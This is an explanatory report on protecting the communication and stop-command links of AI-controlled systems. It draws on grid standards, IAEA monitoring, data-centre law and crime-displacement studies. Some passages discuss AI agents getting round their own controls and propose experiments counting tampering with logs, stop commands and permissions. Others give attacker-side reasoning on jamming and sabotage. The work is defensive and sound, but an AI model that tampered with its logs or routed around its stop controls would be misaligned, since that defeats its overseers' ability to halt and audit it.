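| Wait 30 seconds, then stop at once | About one stop every four days | Vehicle stops after 30 seconds | Vehicles block the road if the jamming lasts |
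| Slow down, then pull over after 30 seconds | About one stop every four days, in a safer place | Vehicle stops once it finds a place | Deliveries stop, but the road stays mostly clear |

The last rule looks best for the delivery fleet, though it depends on software that can find a safe place. If the stop command is sent because an AI system is faulty, that software should be separate from that system.

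The average of 2.4 stops a day also doesn't show the worst case, in which every vehicle stops at once. A fleet that loses all 1,000 links together once every 417 days has the same average as one that loses them one at a time. When many of Baidu's taxis stopped in Wuhan one evening, the problem was that they stopped together and in traffic. The delivery company should therefore test its rule on the whole fleet at once, including whether there are enough places for 1,000 vehicles to pull over.

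The choice is usually easier for a software agent. An agent that processes insurance claims can pause when it loses contact with its monitor, and customers wait a little longer. It should finish or reverse any payment in progress, so that money isn't taken from one account without being added to another. An agent that controls a hospital's ventilation cannot simply pause, so it needs a safe default setting that equipment outside its control can maintain.

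## How are the cables, radio links and buildings protected?

A vehicle that pulls over safely when it loses its link cannot deliver parcels, and its operator cannot see it. To keep the link working despite jamming, digging or bombing, the delivery company needs spare routes, sturdier radio links and some protection for its cables and buildings. Operators of the American electricity grid and inspectors of nuclear sites have much longer experience with such measures than the AI industry does.

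### Spare routes

Suppose the cable from the data centre to the mobile network is out of order 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. The company adds a second cable that is equally reliable. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 0.0001%

That is about 32 seconds a year. But suppose both cables run through one duct under the street, and roadworks or flooding disable everything in the duct 0.05% of the time. The chance of losing both becomes:

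0.0005 + (0.9995 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.000501, or about 0.05%

The shared duct makes the result about 500 times worse.

| Arrangement | Time with no working cable | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One cable, no shared duct | 0.1% | 8.8 hours |
| Two independent cables | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |
| Two cables in the same duct | 0.05% | 4.4 hours |
| One cable in the duct, one elsewhere | 0.00015% | 47 seconds |

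Moving one of the two cables to another street helps far more than adding a third to the same duct, because the duct causes nearly all the remaining outages. Paying two carriers doesn't guarantee separate routes, since carriers often rent space in each other's ducts. The company has to ask both for maps of their routes and check that the cables don't share a bridge, a power supply or the hole where they enter the building.

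A spare also has to work when the company needs it. If the second cable breaks once every ten years and the company tests it once a year, a break goes unnoticed for six months on average. The spare is then out of order about 5% of the time, and the company has no working cable 50 times as often as in the independent case. With weekly tests, the spare is out of order only about 0.1% of the time. Sending every stop command down both cables is simpler still. The vehicle obeys whichever copy arrives first and discards the other because its counter is no longer new.

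These calculations apply only to accidents. A saboteur who knows both routes can cut both cables on the same night, so multiplying the two failure probabilities is meaningless. The second cable still helps because it doubles the number of places he has to find and reach, but that is far less than a thousandfold improvement.

### Radio links that resist jamming

In open space, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, which favours a jammer close to its target. Suppose the mast is 1 km from vehicle 412 and transmits at 20 watts. A jammer 50 metres from the vehicle is 20 times closer, so it needs only 1/400 of the power, or 0.05 watts, to match the mast's signal there. Buildings and antennas change these numbers, but a nearby jammer usually keeps a large advantage.

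**Changing frequency** makes the jammer spread its power. In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver switch channels many times a second, in an order they calculate from a secret key. If there are 50 channels and the jammer blocks one, it spoils about 2% of the transmissions, which the sender can repeat. If it covers all 50, each gets a fiftieth of its power. The jammer in the example would then have to come within about 7 metres of the vehicle to match the mast's signal. A more sophisticated jammer listens for each jump and follows it, so the jumps have to be quick.

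The delivery company uses a public mobile network, so it cannot add its own hopping sequence. It can fit modems that work on several frequency bands and sign contracts with two carriers, after checking that they do not share masts.

A directional antenna concentrates its transmission towards the mast and is less sensitive to signals from elsewhere. This suits a radio link between two buildings, where the antennas never move. A vehicle needs an electronically steered antenna, which costs more. Some of these can also reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jammer, but this fails if the jammer is in line with the mast.

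The company could also add a second type of link, such as a satellite connection. An attacker would then have to jam both, probably with different equipment. Satellite signals are weak when they reach the ground, but an antenna pointed at the sky picks up less interference from a transmitter in the street.

The stop command is much easier to protect than the camera images a vehicle sends back, because it is so short. A 30-byte command takes about a quarter of a second to send at 1,000 bits a second. At the same power, each bit carries 1,000 times as much energy as it would at a million bits a second, so the receiver can detect it through far more noise. The company could therefore reserve a slow, robust radio link for stop commands and short status reports, and accept that a jammer might interrupt the video.

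### Cables on land and at sea

On land, a company can bury a cable deeper, put it in a steel duct and lock the manhole covers. It can also use the fibre as a sensor, because digging nearby shakes the glass and slightly changes the light scattered back along it. Equipment at one end can detect this change and raise an alarm before the digging reaches the cable. The alarm is useful only if someone can get there in time, and on a busy street legitimate roadworks will also set it off.

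Most damage to undersea cables comes from anchors and fishing gear. In shallow water, cable companies plough their cables into the seabed, although a heavy anchor can still reach a buried cable in soft mud. Australia and New Zealand have protection zones around important cables where ships may not anchor or trawl. A similar ban did not stop the captain of the Hong Tai 58 from anchoring. The zones also depend on publishing the cables' positions, which helps captains avoid the cables but shows saboteurs where they are. Publishing the positions is probably better than keeping them secret, since accidents are common and a determined government can find the cables anyway.

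Patrols can limit the damage from incidents they fail to prevent. The Eagle S cut four more cables after Finnish authorities first contacted it, so a coastguard crew able to board quickly might have saved some of them. NATO began extra patrols in the Baltic in January 2025. The Fitburg still damaged two cables there at the end of the year, though one incident doesn't show how many others the patrols prevented.

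**Repair capacity** is less visible than a patrol but may be more useful. Suppose accidents cut each of two independent cables once every five years. If a repair takes two weeks, both cables are down together for about 31 minutes a year on average. If it takes two days, they are down together for about 38 seconds. Repairing seven times faster reduces the overlap by a factor of 49 because each cable is out of service for a seventh as long. Faster repair also shortens the disruption a saboteur can cause with each cut. It requires spare cable, trained crews and, at sea, an available repair ship.

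### The attack on Metcalf

Early on 16 April 2013, someone entered an underground vault near a freeway in San Jose, California, and cut several telephone cables. Power Magazine's *Grid Security Gets Physical* (2014) reports that this happened between 12:58 and 1:07 a.m. and that the telephone and telecommunications cables served the Metcalf electricity substation. At 1:31 a.m., attackers opened fire on the substation with rifles from several directions. According to ASIS International's *The Power of Physical Security* (2015), they fired for almost 20 minutes, knocked out 17 transformers, caused more than $15 million in damage and escaped.

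The electricity company avoided a major blackout by rerouting power around the substation. No customers lost power, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Regulation of Physical Security for the Electric Distribution System*, but the commission's staff thought a similar attack in different circumstances might have been catastrophic. The cables were more vulnerable than the grid because an attacker could reach several of them in one vault.

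At least 24 minutes passed between the last cut and the first shot. If losing several cables at once had triggered an urgent alarm, guards or police might have arrived before the shooting. The delivery company could likewise treat a sudden loss of contact with its data centre as a possible break-in until someone has checked the site. Roadworks or copper thieves would cause most of these alarms, so the company would pay for many wasted journeys.

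The attack led to new rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves mandatory standards written by an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) approved CIP-014, which covers the most critical sites on the high-voltage grid, with effect from January 2015. Owners of large substations must identify which ones could cause instability or cascading blackouts if an attacker disabled them, and an outside reviewer checks their list. The owners then assess threats to those substations and their main control centres, and write a security plan for each.

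### Has the grid standard worked?

Three years after FERC approved CIP-014, the industry was even more concerned about risks to the grid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security*. In December 2022, gunfire in North Carolina cut power to about 45,000 customers, and damage to several substations in Washington State later that month caused more than 14,000 outages, Utility Dive reported. FERC told NERC to study whether the standard covered enough sites, whether owners assessed the risks properly and whether every site needed a minimum level of protection.

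NERC answered in April 2023 that it did not recommend covering more sites at that time, and it rejected a uniform minimum level of protection for all sites. It reasoned that CIP-014 exists to prevent failures from spreading across the grid, so the standard rightly concentrates on the few substations that could cause this. That aim is coherent, but it offers little to a town that loses power when someone shoots at a smaller substation. Secure the Grid Coalition (2023), a campaign group, called an upgrade "long overdue" and wanted regional grid operators' own planning models to determine which substations the standard covers. By mid-2024, NERC (2024) had proposed a revision, CIP-014-4, that would refine the risk assessment.

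Companies reported almost 1,700 physical security incidents in 2022, 10.5% more than in 2021, according to DAA's *NERC Files Report on Effectiveness on CIP-014 Physical Security Standard*. This total can't show whether the standard works, because it includes vandalism and arson, and many of the incidents happened at sites the standard doesn't cover. A fairer test would compare protected substations with similar unprotected ones and check whether attacks shifted from the first group to the second.

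For an AI company, the useful part of CIP-014 is the order of the steps. The owner first works out which single loss would stop everything, then has someone else check the answer, and only then spends money on physical protection such as fences. The delivery company might find that its most critical site is a small telecommunications cabinet where both cables meet.

### Monitoring data between control centres

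A second American standard protects a monitoring channel directly. Grid control centres send each other live measurements, which their operators need to spot developing problems. The first version of the standard, CIP-012-1, requires companies to protect the confidentiality and integrity of that data. When FERC approved it in January 2020, it also ordered NERC to add protection for the availability of the links, because operators can't use a measurement that never arrives, even if it was encrypted.

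The revision, NERC's *CIP-012-2*, covers all three properties. It requires companies to plan how to keep the data available in transit and how to start recovering a lost link. Each company must identify its own methods of reducing the risk (NERC, 2023), so the standard does not prescribe a second cable or a satellite dish. FERC approved the revision in 2024 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves NERC's CIP Reliability Standard on Cyber Security*, 2024). In April 2026, more than six years after FERC's original order, Texas RE's *CIP-012 Remote Connectivity* still described CIP-012-1 as the current version.

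The standard is a good model for AI monitoring because it names the data, the endpoints and the properties to protect, and it requires the companies at both ends to agree on who is responsible for what. But it applies only between control centres, so it would not have covered the cables to the Metcalf substation. It also concerns measurements and the assessments operators make from them, so a similar rule for AI would need a separate provision for stop commands.

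### Monitoring an unwilling party

American grid companies generally want their monitoring to work, but an AI developer may prefer not to be watched by a regulator, like the manager who turned off the noisy monitoring tool. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have worked under such conditions for decades.

Inspectors use three main tools. A **seal** closes a container or cabinet and has unique markings, which inspectors record beforehand so they can recognise a broken or substituted seal when they return. Cameras in tamper-evident housings photograph a room between visits. Some of this equipment signs its data cryptographically and sends it to the agency, which can then detect altered or missing images before the next visit. All three tools only reveal interference, and other governments have to decide how to respond.

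In Iran, the IAEA needed an unbroken record of what a site had produced, which inspectors call continuity of knowledge. Many of the cameras there depended on the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. From February 2021 those cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the recordings while it negotiated over reviving the deal. Later that year the agency found that four cameras from a centrifuge factory at Karaj had been damaged or destroyed. The head of Iran's nuclear programme said the cameras were no longer necessary because the other countries had not kept their promises, according to The Pioneer's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*.

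Iran went further in a letter dated 8 June 2022, telling the IAEA that the extra equipment, including a device that measured uranium enrichment, had to be removed. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*, this affected 27 cameras, while about 40 others stayed because they came under Iran's separate safeguards agreement. Murphy (2022) reported for Reuters that inspectors took down the first cameras on 9 June and stored them, with their recordings, under IAEA seal at the sites.

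The seals could show whether anyone had touched the old recordings, but they could not make up for the cameras having stopped recording. IAEA (2022) concluded that it could not recover full continuity of knowledge about the production of certain centrifuge parts since February 2021. If Iran returned to the deal, inspectors could still check its declarations against the remaining evidence. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, warned that removing the equipment could be "a fatal blow" to the deal, according to DW's *Iran removes nuclear site monitoring cameras* (2022).

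An AI regulator could conclude from this that monitoring should rest on a statute, as the cameras that survived had a firmer legal basis, and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise during a dispute. Recordings should also leave the site as they are made, because a company that holds the only copy can delay its release or lose it. Gaps in monitoring are likely to matter more for AI, because inspectors can return to a factory and count centrifuges but may find no evidence that someone copied a model during a week without monitoring.

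A regulator also has an advantage over the IAEA because it can fine a company, revoke its licence or obtain a court order. None of these measures works on a government that has decided to remove the IAEA's cameras.

### Security duties for data centres

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate data centres as essential services, and MPs had tried to add shutdown powers to it. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to return to it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

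The bill would apply to data centres with at least 1 megawatt (MW) of computing equipment, or at least 10 MW if a company runs the site only for its own needs, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The size of a data centre is easy to measure but a poor guide to the harm that its loss would cause. For example, if the delivery fleet's AI system needed 3 MW, the bill would cover the site if the company rented space in a commercial data centre, but not if it built an identical one for itself. An attack would strand the same 1,000 vehicles in either case.

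Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their systems. According to Mondaq, the definition of a data centre service includes the building and its power supply, cooling and security systems. The details would follow in regulations and codes of practice. An operator would have to notify the communications regulator, Ofcom, and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, and send a full report within 72 hours. Near misses would count if they could have had a significant impact. The maximum fine for serious failures would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

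Operators would also have to warn affected customers, and attackers can forge those warnings. A genuine email telling the delivery company to change its passwords after a security incident looks much like an ordinary fraudulent one. Business Quarter reports advice from Exclaimer that companies should agree on a trusted channel before anything goes wrong. Exclaimer sells email services, so it has a commercial interest, but the advice is sound.

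The European Union regulates the physical protection of data centres mainly through a cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive. It requires operators to manage risks to their systems from all hazards, including threats to the physical environment around the equipment. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals more directly with fences, barriers and access controls, but it exempts digital infrastructure from those duties because NIS2 covers it.

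Legal protection also depends on how far each country has got in implementing NIS2. The Dutch law that does so took effect on 15 August 2026 and applies to about 8,100 organisations, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). Some digital services must report an interruption if it lasts 20 or 30 minutes. Ireland was still at an earlier stage, and its government approved the publication of a bill during 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026).

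Singapore passed a law on 7 October 2026 that requires large data centres to hold licences covering physical security and recovery from fires, floods and power cuts, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. The law applies to data centres that need at least 10 MW or earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres meet one of these conditions. Fines can reach S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore.

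Britain is also trying rewards through its Data Centre Covenant, published on 28 October 2026, under which "strategic" data centres that pass five tests may get faster connections to the electricity grid. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) describes one of these, the security test, as covering secure computing for public services, sharing information with the government and higher cyber standards. A faster connection is very valuable to a developer facing years of delay, so the offer could achieve more than a modest fine, but only until the site is connected.

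### Drones against data centres

Most of these rules are meant for far lighter attacks than those of 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. According to Mint's *Decoded*, the strikes also cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water did further damage. In September, AWS said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and ..." held only at two of the sites. Most customers had recovered by using backups or copying their data to other regions.

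Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf by August, according to a CNN report relayed by United Daily News. A Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv on 23 September. Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex in October, disrupting email, payments and navigation.

Ordinary security helps little against drone attacks. Most industry standards focus on restricting physical access, according to Connor Martin, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted in Stokel-Walker's article for *Scientific American*. Operators can put screens around generators and ventilation equipment, hang nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance, and install radar to detect approaching drones. Stopping a drone is harder, because aviation law usually forbids companies to jam it or shoot it down without official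 permission, and some drones transmit no radio signal to jam.

Keeping backup capacity far away worked better. MiroHost, the hosting company that owned the Kyiv data centre, had reserved enough capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to replace it, so losing the building affected only about one customer in 20. A single campaign of strikes can reach two data centres in the same war zone. The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* points out that laws requiring data to stay inside a country can prevent companies from spreading the risk.

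To locate 1,000 vehicles and bring them to a safe stop, the delivery company needs a small server in another region with current keys, a list of vehicles and its own connection to the mobile network. It probably doesn't need a complete second copy of its AI system abroad. The company should also keep the monitoring tool and the latest log hashes in the other region, so that a fire cannot destroy both the AI system and the evidence of what it was doing.

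If the company does keep a full spare, it has to distinguish a failure from a deliberate stop, because backup systems normally start when the main one stops responding. An operator who shuts down a faulty AI system in one country could find that an identical copy in another has taken over the fleet, unless her stop command also reaches the spare and prevents it from starting.

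## Do technical defences stop attackers or send them elsewhere?

Once the delivery fleet rejects forged commands, an attacker can give up or attack something else. Studies of ordinary crime suggest that many offenders give up. When Dutch cars gained electronic immobilisers, thefts of older cars rose enough to cancel about a third of the benefit, but car theft still fell substantially overall. Terrorists and armies seem to switch more readily. Almost no one has measured how people who attack AI links respond.

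### How often crime moves

The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefit, in which unprotected targets also become safer. If half the delivery vehicles check commands, an attacker who can't tell which half may leave them all alone.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier to commit at a particular place or against a particular target. Most evaluations looked for more than one kind of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results for each kind.

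| What changes | An example from the fleet | Times researchers looked | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Attacks move to the company's vehicles in another city | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | An extortionist takes up parcel theft | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | He forges commands to a rival's vehicles | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | He steals an operator's key | 49 | 22% | 12% |
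| Time | He waits for the night shift | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Thirteen of the evaluations in the review allowed a comparison between the crime prevented and the crime that moved to another place. When crime did move, usually less moved than was prevented. The review did not count displacement to a new attacker, as when a gang replaces a hacker who has quit.

These percentages are a rough guide. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is weaker than proof of either. Researchers also looked mostly at neighbouring places, where crime is easy to count. They checked only 49 times whether offenders had changed their method, which is probably the change that matters most for a control channel. Researchers can also miss displacement when offenders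 move to places that share no data or to crimes that few victims report.

Later work has not overturned the main finding. Research on policing concentrated in small areas found less crime there and no significant change nearby, with a tendency towards diffusion (crime falling in nearby areas too). The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) concludes that diffusion and offenders giving up often outweigh displacement. *The Bounty of Buffers* (Lee and McCrie, 2024) found that burglar alarms greatly reduced burglary, with no sign that burglars had moved from the protected houses to others nearby.

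### Measuring the part that moved

Lee and McCrie based their analysis on the weighted displacement quotient, a measure from Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*. It compares protected sites (A), nearby unprotected sites (B) and a comparison area (C) that displacement is unlikely to reach:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

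The subscript 0 means before the protection and 1 means after. Suppose attacks fall from 100 to 60 at protected depots, rise from 50 to 60 at nearby ones and stay at 200 in the comparison area:

WDQ = (60/200 − 50/200) / (60/200 − 100/200) = 0.05 / −0.20 = −0.25

The protected depots had 40 fewer attacks and the nearby ones had 10 more, so a quarter of the gain was displaced. If attacks at the nearby depots had fallen to 40 instead, the quotient would be +0.25, which indicates diffusion. A quotient below −1 means that attacks rose more at the nearby depots than they fell at the protected ones.

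The choice of comparison area can change the conclusion. If attacks there had risen from 200 to 240, the quotient would be zero, because attacks at the nearby depots also rose by 20%. There would then be nothing to suggest that attacks had moved from the protected depots to the nearby ones.

The quotient also doesn't show how much of the change is due to chance. Wheeler's *Using weights in regression examples* demonstrates an alternative, the weighted displacement difference, which comes with an error estimate. In the depot example, the net fall is 30 attacks. If attacks occur independently and at random, the standard error is about 26, so the whole fall could easily be due to chance.

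### Cars that check the key

An electronic immobiliser works much like authentication of a stop command. A chip in the car key transmits a code, and the engine starts only if the code is correct. The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998.

van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, compared theft rates for 24 car models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. Manufacturers made the device standard in different models in different years, which let the researchers separate its effect from the age of the cars and the general decline in theft. They report that the device reduced a car's risk of theft by 72%. Once protected cars were on the market, theft of unprotected ones rose by 26%, which left a net reduction of 46%.

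Those percentages are inexact because the researchers read them directly from the coefficients of a model that predicts the logarithm of the theft rate. That reading is accurate only for small changes. Converted exactly, the 72% reduction becomes 51%, the 26% rise becomes 30% and the net reduction becomes 37%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40%. It estimates that manufacturers had to fit immobilisers to 34 cars, at €50 each, to prevent one theft. The displacement estimate is less certain than the protective effect because it is barely statistically significant.

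Displacement probably faded as owners scrapped their older cars. Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, argues that the Dutch study measured it when unprotected cars were still plentiful, so its net figure is too low. In American data, he found that thefts of vehicles with immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched group. He also cites a review in which 15 of 16 studies found that the devices reduced theft. He claims that immobilisers caused the whole American decline, but this is harder to establish because policing and other security features changed over the same three decades.

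The thieves who gave up seem to have been mainly opportunists. In the Dutch study, the device worked about twice as well for small, cheap cars as for larger ones. Joyriders often took the small cars, while the larger ones attracted more professionals. *Origins of Crime Drop* (Farrell and Brown, 2015) notes that attempted thefts fell later than completed ones, which suggests that some thieves kept trying for a while before they quit. The delivery company should likewise expect failed forgeries to continue after it turns on authentication.

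More determined thieves stole keys from showrooms, homes and jackets in restaurants, or hauled the car away on a truck. They took about ten years to learn how to reprogram the car's electronics and start the engine without the original key.

The same two economists found a different pattern in housing. The Netherlands has required burglary-proof doors and windows in new homes since 1999. *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* estimates that this rule cut the annual burglary rate in new homes from 1.1% to 0.8%, and burglars also seemed to avoid older homes right beside them. This may be because burglars choose a street before they choose a house, whereas car thieves can pick out an older model in any street, helped by Dutch number plates that show roughly when a car was made.

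### Cards with chips

When a new check covers only one of several channels, attackers can move to the others, as happened with payment cards in Britain. The country switched from magnetic stripes and signatures to chips and PINs in the mid-2000s. The chip calculates a new code for each purchase, so a copy of the stripe no longer works in a shop that requires the chip. Fraud with lost and stolen cards fell, but fraud by telephone and internet, where no machine reads the chip, rose. Criminals also used copied stripes in countries whose shops had not yet switched to chips.

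It is uncertain how much of the online fraud had moved there from shops, because online shopping was growing quickly in the same years and online fraud would probably have grown even without chip cards. A sound estimate would divide online fraud by online spending and compare countries that introduced chip cards at different times.

Stronger checks do not always push fraud elsewhere. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, cheque fraud fell greatly, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports no sign that offenders moved to the other crimes researchers thought likely. Card fraudsters may have had a better alternative, because they could use the same stolen card numbers online. If the delivery company authenticates commands on the radio link but leaves an old software interface open, attackers have a similar alternative.

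### Airports and embassies

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how each type of attack responded to new policies and to the other types. Hijackings fell after screening began, but other hostage-takings and assassinations increased.

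Enders later described the shift from hijackings to kidnappings and similar attacks as one-for-one, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. That would give a displacement quotient of about −1, meaning the total number of attacks did not fall. The detectors could still have saved lives, because a hijacking usually endangers many more people than a kidnapping. The quotient doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every attack equally.

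Other changes make it hard to isolate the detectors' effect. Landes's *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* reports that the authorities caught every hijacker between 1973 and 1976, and that sentences averaged almost 30 years from 1972 to 1974. *Testing a rational choice model* finds that fewer hijackers tried to divert aircraft to Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. It also finds that new attempts became less likely once metal detectors and police checkpoints made arrest more certain, which suggests that the detectors helped.

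The evidence for displacement is weaker than the one-for-one figure suggests. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) followed terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived, and found that some kinds of attack increased and others declined. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven with at least moderately rigorous evaluations. It accepts that detectors reduce hijackings but says only that other attacks may have replaced those hijackings.

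Attacks on embassies are a closer parallel to an attack on an endpoint. Sandler told the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that stronger embassy buildings suffered fewer attacks, but that assassinations of officials and soldiers outside the compounds increased. Lum and colleagues found no clear benefit from protecting embassies and diplomats. Both findings could be right, because if attackers move from the building to the people who work in it, a count that combines the two kinds of attack will hardly change.

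### Jammed drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies fly small attack drones by radio and jam the other side's links. Jamming protects the drones' targets, and each side has tried to get around it. From 2024, first Russian and then Ukrainian units used drones controlled through an optical fibre that unwinds as they fly, so they need no radio signal. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, but armies accept these drawbacks for a link that cannot be jammed.

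A protected link gives the other side more reason to attack something else. Both armies hang nets over roads, shoot at the drones and hunt for the crews who fly them. Crews are attractive targets because they can launch many drones and take longer to replace than a drone. But both armies were already hunting crews when most drones used radio, so protected links can explain only part of these attacks.

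This evidence comes from soldiers, officials and journalists, and has no comparison group. Neither army publishes reliable counts of attacks by method, so nobody can calculate how much displacement occurred. The war shows that a well-funded opponent can change methods within months, whereas Dutch car thieves took about a decade to defeat the immobiliser's electronics.

### What an attacker does next

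A simple model explains why the same defence can stop one attacker and redirect another. An attacker compares the expected payoff of each option:

payoff = chance of success × prize − cost

In this hypothetical case, with invented figures, an extortionist expects $100,000 if he halts the delivery fleet. His costs include equipment, time and the expected punishment. He has ruled out jamming and cutting cables because the company has spare routes. Payoffs and costs are in thousands of dollars.

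| Attack | Chance of success | Cost | Payoff with no protection | Company authenticates commands | It also authenticates reports | It also requires two approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a stop command | 80% | 5 | 75 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Forge reports of brake faults, so that operators stop the fleet | 50% | 15 | 35 | 35 | −15 | −15 |
| Steal an operator's key | 30% | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | −11 |
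| Bribe an operator | 40% | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −44 |
| Corrupt a supplier's software | 50% | 60 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With no protection, the attacker forges a stop command. If the company authenticates commands, he falsifies reports on the monitoring link to trick the operators into stopping the fleet themselves. If the company authenticates reports too, he steals a key. If two people must also approve a full stop, he needs two keys, which doubles his cost and cuts his chance of success to 9%. Every option now has a negative payoff, so he gives up.

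The defences help even before the attacker gives up, because they cut his best payoff from $75,000 to $35,000 and then to $20,000. Some people who would commit a crime for $75,000 would not do so for $20,000.

If the attacker instead expects a larger prize, $500,000, corrupting the supplier is worth $190,000 to him even after the company has adopted all three defences. The measures that make a small extortionist give up would send this one to the supplier, much as immobilisers discouraged joyriders more than professional car thieves.

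Real attackers don't know these numbers, and they prefer methods they have used before. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that people who commit crimes for money are more likely to look for another target than people who act out of emotion. For example, an operator with a grievance against the delivery company gains little from attacking its rival. Even motivated offenders need time to learn a new method, so a defence can reduce attacks for a while before displacement begins.

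In Enders's account of terrorism, a metal detector makes one kind of attack harder, which gives terrorists a reason to switch to another. Freezing their money reduces what they can spend on any attack, according to the University of Alabama. Similarly, police who seize an extortionist's servers and bank account make every attack in the table harder, whereas authentication affects only some of them.

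### How far the cases resemble AI links

Car immobilisers are the closest match to an authenticated control channel. They check a code before they accept a command, cost little and come as standard on every new car. Their history suggests that authentication by default would prevent many forgeries, send some attackers to older systems and make keys more attractive to steal. The comparison is limited, however, because a car thief can profit from almost any car and has to be near it, while someone who forges commands over the internet may care about only one company and may be in another country.

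The encouraging results from streets and neighbourhoods apply less well to online attacks. Burglars stay near places they know, but online attackers can reach a distant server as easily as a local one. They tend to stay with software they understand, so an attacker blocked by one delivery company could move to another that uses the same fleet program, even on a different continent. Researchers who look for displacement should therefore group targets by software as well as by location.

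Diffusion may also be weaker online, because it depends partly on uncertainty about which targets have protection. An attacker can find out whether a server demands authentication by sending it one request. If it does, he can try another server, and the surveys of MCP servers described earlier found thousands without authentication. Protection that he can't detect from outside, such as an alarm for unusual commands, is more likely to benefit other servers too.

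Terrorism and war are better guides to what a hostile government might do. Such a government has money, staff and several ways to achieve the same result, so it could easily attack a supplier or a cable instead if the command link is protected. The evidence is too poor to predict how often that would happen.

An AI system that tries to get round its own controls does not closely resemble any of these cases. Displacement is limited among human offenders partly because learning a new method takes effort. A software agent that finds one route blocked may be able to try dozens of others within minutes, with almost no effort. If so, closing one route would achieve little unless the agent's harness closed the others too.

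Developers can test whether a defence diverts an AI agent to other targets far more easily than criminologists can test this with burglars. They could run the same agent on the same task 2,000 times in an isolated environment, protect the log in a random half of the runs, and count every attempt to tamper with the log, the stop command, the approval checkpoint or the agent's own permissions. If the agent tampered with the log in 40 fewer runs when it was protected, but tampered with other targets in 10 more, the diverted attempts would offset a quarter of the reduction. Random assignment would rule out most other explanations for the difference, though the agent might behave differently outside the test.

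To study human attackers, researchers need counts of attacks on real fleets, including attempts that the defence blocked. Each record should give the date, the channel, the method and whether the attack succeeded. Researchers also need to know when each company turned on its protection and what happened at similar companies that had not yet done so. A manufacturer that made signing standard in different models in different years would allow the same kind of comparison as the immobiliser did.

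A study large enough to show that a defence works could still be far too small to show whether attackers moved elsewhere. Suppose each fleet suffers three attacks a year and authentication halves that number. If attacks are random and independent, researchers would need to observe about 16 fleets for a year before and a year after authentication is introduced to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall. To detect that a quarter of the prevented attacks had moved to an equal number of unprotected fleets, they would need about 350 fleets in each group.
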